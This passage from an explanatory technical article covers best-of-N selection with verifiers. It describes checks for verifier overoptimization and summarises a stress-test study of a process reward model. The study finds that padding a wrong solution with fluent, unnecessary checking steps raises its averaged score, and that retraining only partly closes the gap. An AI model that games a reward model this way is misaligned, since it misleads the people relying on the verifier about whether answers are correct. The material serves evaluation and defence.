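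For the four candidates A to D, this gives a correct answer 50% of the time with one or two candidates, 25% with three and 0% with four. One task is weak evidence, but an average over several hundred tasks can show whether adding candidates has begun to lower accuracy. With 400 tasks and 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so a small decline could be due to chance.

The average true reward of the pool can be computed from the same labels, and it is the expected reward of a random choice from that pool. If the verifier's choice is no better than this average, the score isn't helping. The average is a safer baseline than old results for the generator alone, since the tasks or the generator may have changed.

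A developer has to check calibration separately for all candidates and for the selected ones, because a score can be accurate for the whole pool and still overstate the selected candidates' chance of success, as in the earlier example with easy and hard problems. Scores from preference-trained reward models aren't probabilities, so the developer first has to fit a curve that converts them into a chance of success, using tasks that aren't part of the calibration check.

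The developer should also track the spread of scores within each pool over time and compare it with the verifier's noise. Rewording a few candidates and scoring them again can help estimate that noise. If the spread and the noise are about the same size, the ranking is mostly noise.

Finally, an independent verifier can rescore the candidates. In the earlier model with normal errors, the highest-scoring of 64 candidates had an average score of 3.31 but an average true reward of 1.66. A second verifier with independent errors would give that candidate 1.66 on average, revealing the full overstatement. If the two verifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would give it 2.48 on average, revealing only half of the overstatement. The second verifier's scores must also not be used for selection, because the search would then start to favour its errors too.

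| Check | Failure that it detects | Failure that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rejected candidates and scores | The search had a better answer and dropped it | The generator never wrote a good answer |
| Measure true reward at several values of *N* | The search has stalled or passed its peak | A decline beyond the largest pool, or on a few tasks while the average rises |
| Compare with a random choice from the pool | The score adds nothing or does harm | Every candidate is bad, so both choices are equally poor |
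| Check calibration on selected answers | The score overstates the winners | The score is right on average but can't rank the candidates for one task |
| Track the spread of scores | The candidates are too alike for the verifier to rank | All the candidates have high scores that they don't deserve |
| Rescore with an independent verifier | The first verifier has errors of its own | Both verifiers make the same error |

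Labelling takes the most work, since 64 candidates for each of 400 tasks make 25,600 answers. To reduce it, the developer can have reviewers label only the selected answers and a random sample of the rest. That is enough for the calibration check and the comparison with random choice, but the full curve for each *N* needs more labels.

### What a clean stress test can certify

Those checks cover answers that the search has already produced, while a stress test tries to create wrong answers that the verifier would score highly. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) starts with correct solutions and looks for edits that make the final answer wrong but raise the PRM's score. Searching for the single worst edit tends to find many versions of the same edit, so the paper uses quality-diversity search, which divides edits into 25 cells, by five kinds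 and five sizes, and keeps the most damaging edit in each.

Researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on GSM8K problems. When a solution's score was the average of its step scores, the search found 44 successful edits across 16.8% of 107 problems. The largest increase in score was 0.294, but edits raised the score by more than 0.1 on only 3.7% of the problems. When a solution's score was its lowest step score, the search found one successful edit.

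The trick was to add fluent, unnecessary checking steps. Suppose that the steps of a wrong solution score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.75. Four extra steps that each score 0.95 raise the average to 0.85, while the minimum stays at 0.3. A stress test therefore has to include the rule that combines the step scores, because that rule can determine whether the same PRM is easy or hard to fool. An edit can still raise the minimum by rewriting the weakest step. On the harder MATH-500 problems, 19 edits succeeded against the minimum, although the largest gain was only 0.020.

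It is tempting to conclude that a verifier is nearly safe once developers have found and fixed the problems in 96% of the cells. Shihab and Afrin tested this idea on a simulated grid of 576 cells in which they knew how serious every flaw was. They fixed each cell that the search had reached and looked at the worst flaw left, on a scale where the worst original flaw was 1:

| Cells fixed | Worst remaining flaw |
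|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

If the fixes hold and don't make other cells worse, coverage limits the average flaw and the share of cells that can still contain a serious one. It doesn't limit the worst flaw, which may be in a cell that the search for flaws missed. A search through thousands of candidates is especially likely to find such a flaw.

Shihab and Afrin prove that a worst-case guarantee needs two more facts. One is a limit *L* on how fast the damage can change between similar edits, and the other is the largest distance *d* from any possible edit to one that the developers have tested. If every tested edit now raises the score by at most ε, no edit can raise it by more than

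$$\varepsilon + Ld$$

Nobody knows *L* or *d* with any confidence for edits written in ordinary language. When the researchers put rough estimates from the Qwen test into the formula, the limit was 0.02 if they had tested all 25 cells and 0.48 otherwise. They don't treat even 0.02 as a guarantee, because two edits in the same cell can be quite different and other kinds of edit lie outside the grid.

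They also retrained the PRM on the edits that had fooled it and attacked it again on 54 other problems. The number of problems with a successful edit fell from eight to between two and four, depending on the run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2, still more than half its original size. The PRM became better at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities. Retraining on randomly chosen edits worked at least as well, so the 25-cell search is valuable for its organised record of failures. Every successful edit used in the retraining was padding, so the results don't show whether retraining would protect against other kinds of edit.

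A broken test can also make a PRM appear to have no weaknesses. When Shihab and Afrin tried to test a PRM from Skywork, their software couldn't read its step scores and returned zero for every solution. No edit could raise the score, so the test found no weaknesses. They excluded the result and recommend checking that the software reproduces known scores from the PRM before testing it.
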